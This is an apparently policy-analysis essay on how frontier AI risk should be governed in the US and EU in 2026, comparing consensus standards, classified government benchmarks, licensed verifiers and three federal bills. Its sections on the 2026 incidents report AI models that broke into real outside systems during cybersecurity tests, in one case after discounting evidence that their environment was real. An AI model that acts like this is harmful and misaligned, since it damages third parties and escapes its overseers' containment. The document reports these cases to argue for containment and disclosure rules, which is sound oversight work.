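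The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and a security centre run by MITRE, as independent assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that do long-term work for the government and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. They would check the evaluations, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST, consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

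The second change seems easy to justify. A list of qualifications would reveal nothing about the benchmark, and NIST regularly writes public criteria after consulting other agencies.

The research centres are a less complete remedy. The Federation points out that they take no money from AI developers and so have no stake in whether a model is covered, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might therefore readily report a broken test question but hesitate to report that the whole benchmark measures the wrong thing. This would still be better than no check. The Federation considers the added time manageable, although even one week would use nearly a quarter of the 30 days.

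### The case for secrecy and speed

The White House has not publicly explained why it is keeping the framework secret, but there are good reasons to withhold parts of the scheme. The test questions have to stay out of developers' training data, and realistic hacking tests may draw on methods and software flaws that the NSA wants to hide from adversaries. A developer that knew the exact threshold could design a model to fall just below it. Companies are also more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep information about it confidential.

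Speed is also an advantage. The government went from an order to a finished framework in 60 days, whereas an ISO committee that began work in June 2026 might publish in 2029. Administration officials also cite competition. At an event on 1 October, Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to counter China (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*).

These arguments are much stronger for the benchmark than for the framework. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. The framework presumably sets out how a company applies, how officials protect the company's model and who may become a trusted partner. Most of that seems unlikely to help a hacker. The government claims that at least part of the framework is classified, which outsiders cannot check.

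Secrecy also creates security problems. Companies that were not invited cannot prepare, and allied governments have to guess what the United States is testing for. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about many models.

### Is it voluntary in practice?

Formally, a developer can refuse testing without consequences. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

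Critics think the testing is less voluntary than it looks. Protect Democracy calls the scheme a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its complaint, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Constantin (2026) argues in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that a classified benchmark and a 30-day window together amount to a gate that companies cannot challenge.

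The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's experience. In June 2026, the same month as the order, the government placed export controls on the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market. Anthropic could offer them again after working with the government on their security. Although the framework did not exist yet, OpenAI then worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month.

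Any developer could see that the government was able to stop a release without a licensing law and had recently done so. Knowing this, a company would probably rather show its model to officials early than have them discover a problem after launch. But this doesn't prove that fear of export controls made the other companies cooperate. OpenAI had agreed to early testing in 2024, and Google had signed in May. Nor was the government punishing a company for staying out, since Anthropic had one of the two oldest agreements.

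The pressure is much weaker on other developers. A Chinese company that posts its model's weights online has no American release date to protect. Officials discussed open-source models with the companies in August, according to Axios, but a voluntary review before release can do little about a model if its developer doesn't request one.

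## Whether consensus standards suit frontier AI risk

The White House built its testing scheme for frontier models without the standards bodies, and several members of Congress now want to put a regulator in charge. Critics make four separate claims against relying on private consensus standards for frontier AI:

- Standards take longer to write than a generation of models lasts.
- The science of measuring AI risk is too immature to standardise.
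- Companies would be writing the rules for harms that fall on other people.
- Companies can ignore voluntary rules, or claim to follow them without anyone checking.

These claims imply different remedies. Speeding up a standards committee would not make companies follow its standards, and requiring a test by law would not make it accurate.

### Slow committees and short-lived models

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, while developers replace their leading AI models within months. In September 2024, Belfield expected government evaluations to begin in earnest with GPT-5, Gemini 2, Claude 4 and Llama 4 (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). An ISO standard for testing those models, if proposed that month, would be due in about September 2027, but their developers had replaced all four by the end of 2026.

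Defenders of consensus standards reply that standards bodies can publish some kinds of document faster. In about a year, ISO can issue a "workshop agreement", which participants in an open meeting write outside the usual committees. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published a specification on AI cybersecurity in April 2025, about three months after the British government issued the code of practice on which it was based. The government had consulted on that code the previous summer, so the process took roughly a year. Civil servants did much of the preparation, so this example supports NIST's zero drafts more than it supports committees working alone.

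A standard can also outlast the models if it describes a process. A rule that someone must test every new model, record the results and have the authority to stop a release will work equally well for next year's model. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. But as Saparning points out, ISO certification shows that an organisation followed the right procedures, not that a particular system should be allowed to run. Process rules tend to last longer than the other parts of a standard, but they also tend to reveal less about how dangerous a model is.

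Defenders also warn that a government could lock in a bad rule. Laws that use computing power to decide which models to regulate illustrate the risk. Belfield explains that regulators would prefer to go by a model's abilities, but often learn about those only after training or even release. They therefore use the computing power used in training as a proxy, and 10^26 operations became the common threshold. If developers find more efficient training methods, a dangerous model could fall below it. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time, but New York's frontier AI law still uses the same number. This is a good argument against putting technical numbers in statutes, though a weaker one against a regulator that can change its own rules.

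The speed claim is therefore convincing for standards that specify tests for particular dangers, but much less so for rules about how a company organises its testing.

### Requirements without methods

In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It said the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites". Evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits are among the most important obligations, and they depend on methods that do not exist yet.

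If Congress required an audit of hacking ability before anyone had settled the method, two honest auditors could get different results for the same model. One might give the model good tools and ten attempts at each task, and report that it completes 60 percent of the tasks. The other might give it basic tools and one attempt at each, and report 25 percent. If the law banned models that score above 50 percent, the model would be illegal according to the first report and legal according to the second.

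A regulator would have the same measurement problem as a standards committee. The NSA, for example, also has to decide how many attempts to allow in its classified benchmark. Whether a regulator or a committee writes the rules, immature measurement is a reason to delay strict numerical limits and fund research.

Government testers have one advantage, which is that they can change a test quickly and use their judgment about a surprising result, whereas a published standard stays the same until the committee revises it. Belfield describes another way to use judgment, the "safety case", which operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce. The developer submits a structured argument, with evidence, that a training run is acceptably safe, and independent experts look for flaws in it. This can work without a single agreed test, provided the reviewers know enough to find the flaws.

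The defenders' best reply is that people can agree on how to report a test long before they agree on which score is dangerous. A standard could require every evaluator to state the number of attempts, the tools available and whether the model's safeguards were on. That would show readers why the two auditors in the example above disagreed. A committee could probably write this modest standard now.

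### Companies and harms to other people

A developer pays the full cost of a safety measure but bears only part of the harm if it goes without one. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, compares AI with social media, where he says Congress failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

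Security provides some evidence for this claim. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, compare three goals that security engineers usually treat together:

| Goal | What it means for an AI model | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The service keeps running | Market incentives address it well |
| Confidentiality | Nobody steals the model's weights | Partly addressed |
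| Integrity | Nobody secretly changes how the model behaves | Insufficient attention |

An outage costs the developer revenue immediately. A hidden change in a model's behaviour might mainly hurt the developer's customers, or their customers, and the developer might not discover it for months. The incentives claim would predict this pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is the two researchers' judgment, not figures for what companies spend. The researchers also accept that integrity failures would damage a company's reputation.

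Defenders answer that only the developers have the necessary expertise. That is a stronger argument for letting developers decide how to run a test than for letting them decide how much risk to accept. Defenders could add that companies in the private sector have different interests. The sector includes Hugging Face, the AI company that an OpenAI model attacked in July 2026, as well as the banks and cloud providers that hackers would target. A standards committee that included enough of these companies would have members with good commercial reasons to demand strict rules on cyber risk. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the likely victims are the general public, who do not send delegates to committees.

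Companies could also influence rules written outside standards bodies. In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the draft only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

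In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns and could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic calls the proposals "sensible policies" and says it has advocated them publicly since June. Politico found that the wording mirrors California's laws, so the company did not invent the threshold for its own convenience.

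Engineering tests cannot show that 50 casualties is the right threshold. Under this draft, officials could not block a model that could kill 40 people in a cyberattack if the expected damage stayed under $1 billion. Elected legislators should set the threshold, even though companies lobby them too.

### Promises that nobody has to keep

The clearest evidence on compliance comes from eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make in 2023, on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. The average score was about half the available points, and most companies got nothing for securing their model weights. The study could not credit work that companies kept secret, which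 matters especially for security, so actual compliance was probably somewhat better.

The accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, though the White House has since tightened it a little. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, which handles AI policy, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline does not settle what those auditors should test.

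Legal risk also discourages companies from making voluntary promises. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible, but if lawyers treat every promise as possible evidence in an investigation, companies will make fewer and vaguer promises.

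Defenders point out that buyers, insurers and courts can all press a company to follow a formally voluntary standard. A stronger answer is the toy safety standard F963, which a private committee wrote and Congress made mandatory. It shows that who writes a standard can be decided separately from whether companies must follow it. The evidence on broken promises is fairly strong and counts against leaving frontier AI standards voluntary, but it doesn't count against having private bodies write them.

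### The 2026 incidents as a test case

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, other developers reported that their models had also broken into real systems. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September, all during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN (August 2026) reported a similar incident at Meta, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

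A consensus standard could have required precautions like these:

- Keep test systems off the internet unless a named manager has approved the connection.
- Check the isolation before every test, and cancel the test if the check fails.
- List the systems that the model may touch, with their owners' consent.
- Monitor the test while it runs, with a reliable way to stop it.
- Tell the owner of any outside system that the model enters within a fixed time, such as 72 hours.

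None of these rules requires defining a safe model or scoring a model's abilities. An assessor could check them one at a time, much as assessors check defence suppliers against the requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. The measurement claim is therefore weak when applied to these rules.

The claim about speed holds up better. A committee would have had to start in about mid-2023 to publish an ISO standard on this subject by July 2026, and few organisations were then running the realistic hacking tests on AI agents that the standard would have covered. Work on a workshop agreement or a NIST guideline could have started in early 2025 and finished before the incidents, if anyone had seen the need.

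Developers could already take more general precautions, such as basic isolation, without waiting for a standards committee. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, includes separating networks and keeping test systems apart from live ones.

Checking is therefore the most important problem. Anthropic had announced in January 2025 that it was certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but certification did not prevent the incidents. An auditor of a management system reads policies, interviews staff and samples records, so a company with a good isolation policy could pass even if one test system was connected to the internet by mistake. The most reliable safeguard would be an automatic check before each test. The auditor would then confirm that the check works and that nobody can skip it. CAISI could have helped design such a check, but not enforce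 it.

Government testers need containment rules as much as companies do, which complicates the case for simply handing the job to the government. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the model attacked a real software project. The institute says the attack did no harm.

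The companies reacted quickly once they knew about the problem. By 9 October Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. No standards body could have changed a company's practice that fast. But the decision bound only Anthropic, which could reverse it at any time, and it came after the models had entered other people's systems.

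The incidents support a legal duty to contain models during tests and to tell the victims when containment fails, with a technical document that explains how to comply. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed something similar. Because of the attack on Hugging Face, he wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, one of the main federal AI bills (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

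### The European Union's late standards

The European Union already divides the work this way. Its AI Act sets the duties, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail. For example, a company that makes software for screening job applicants must manage the software's risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The "harmonised" standards explain how to do these things, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover.

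In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the AI standards by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, such as small drafting groups for the most delayed texts and permission to skip a final vote. They aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late.

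Part of the difficulty was that the Europeans could not simply reuse the international texts. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk largely from the point of view of the organisation and its objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European committee therefore wrote its own standard on quality management. This weakens the defenders' argument from trade, because one international standard can save companies from meeting different rules in every market only if it meets the legal requirements in those markets.

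The delay in the standards then helped to delay the law:

| High-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 and gave the missing standards as a main reason. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have started.

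Late standards were only one cause. Several governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act, and companies had lobbied against its cost. But the late standards were probably the Commission's most persuasive argument, because companies could fairly say they did not yet know what compliance would involve.

The EU chose to postpone the duties even though companies can legally comply with the AI Act without a harmonised standard, and the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission could have used that power for the most urgent duties. Its original proposal would have tied the start of the duties partly to its own decision that standards and other support were ready. That would have given companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly, so fixed dates are better in this respect.

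The European Union introduced a code of practice for general-purpose AI, including frontier models, without waiting for harmonised standards. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups, and finished in July 2025, about two months late. One chapter covers severe risks from the most capable models. A developer can sign the code to help show that it complies with the AI Act, or find another way to comply, as Meta chose to do.

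The experts consulted widely but did not need consensus or a vote of national bodies. This made the code much faster to produce than the harmonised standards, but gave people who disagreed with it less power to change it. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a subject that changes as quickly as frontier AI.

### Three federal bills

Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would replace much of the voluntary system. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

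The original FRONTIER Act had bipartisan support. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's duties, including incident reports and audits, depend on the developer's size. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (R-Utah), and Don Beyer (D-Virginia).

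The last column of this table is a judgment about where each bill would still need technical documents from outside the government.

| Proposal | What the government would decide | Who would evaluate models | What it would leave to consensus standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Whether to block a dangerous model, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | A great deal, including what counts as good practice |
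| MONITOR Act | Whether to approve each advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Test methods and the qualifications of verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, and whether to block a model | Government evaluators inside the companies | Terms, documentation and routine company processes |

The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI the most. The draft would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

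To enforce a limit on how fast capabilities grow, CAISI would need a convincing way to measure capabilities across very different models. The measurement problem therefore affects the strongest bill most. The draft also allows limits on the "inputs" to development. CAISI could measure an input such as computing power more easily, but that approach has the weakness Belfield describes.

The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This addresses incentives more directly than a standard does. If developers had to compensate companies whose systems their models entered, they would have a financial reason to isolate their tests properly, even if no standard required it. Liability works poorly for the worst disasters, though, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

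The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, which no standards body could do, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. A consensus standard begun in early 2026 might be finished at about the same time, so legislation would not necessarily be faster.

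A narrower House bill would only let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would leave standards bodies' work alone, but officials would still need some way to decide which models were risky enough to restrict.

### Licensed private verifiers

The "independent verification organisations" in two of the bills are a compromise between government inspection and self-regulation. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a version of the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government decides what results it wants, licenses private organisations to achieve them, and requires every developer to hire one. The verifiers can pay experts more than the civil service can and change their methods without waiting for a new law.

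Developers may shop for the most lenient verifier, and Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard this is to prevent by law. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator that found an imminent risk covered by the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. But the evaluator would still know that a harsh report might lose it the next contract. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities also paid for the ratings.

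Congress could reduce this danger by having the regulator choose each developer's verifier and collect the fees. The regulator could also repeat a sample of the tests and revoke the licence of a verifier that missed something serious. Repeating the tests would require a competent government tester, so private verifiers would reduce the need for an office like CAISI but not remove it.

Consensus standards would be useful for AI auditing. Saparning complains that AI auditors use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. A standards body could set rules for verifiers' qualifications, independence and reporting, and the regulator could require every licensed verifier to follow them. The standards body would not have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

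### A NIST security standard for developers

A more modest option would keep NIST in its present role. Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary NIST frameworks with concrete guidance on protecting an AI system from theft and secret changes to the model throughout its development. Developers would need strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and records of where their training data came from.

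NIST could start from the five levels of security for model weights that the research organisation RAND has defined, which range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable governments. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level. NIST could turn these levels into requirements that an assessor can check, as it did with SP 800-171, and add the rules on isolated testing that the 2026 incidents showed were necessary.

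The framework's weak point is that it is voluntary. Banerjee and Aarne themselves say that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce the investment needed. NIST's guidance would make the work easier and cheaper to plan, but a company could still decline to pay for it. Federal buyers could require the framework in contracts, or Congress could require it of every frontier developer. Either would be a smaller step than licensing models, because security rules do not require officials to judge how dangerous a model is. For the same reason, security rules would not stop a developer from releasing a well-protected model that could help someone make a weapon.

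### Status in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. The SAFE AI sponsors released their draft text only on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, a month before the current Congress ends.

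The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January. The firm also expects lawmakers to ask CAISI about its current evaluations and standards work, and how leadership and staff changes have affected its independence.

The new Democratic majorities will still be too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. WilmerHale counts 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate, while an override takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. A law would need either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes, and so far Maloy is the only Republican who has formally backed any of the three main bills.
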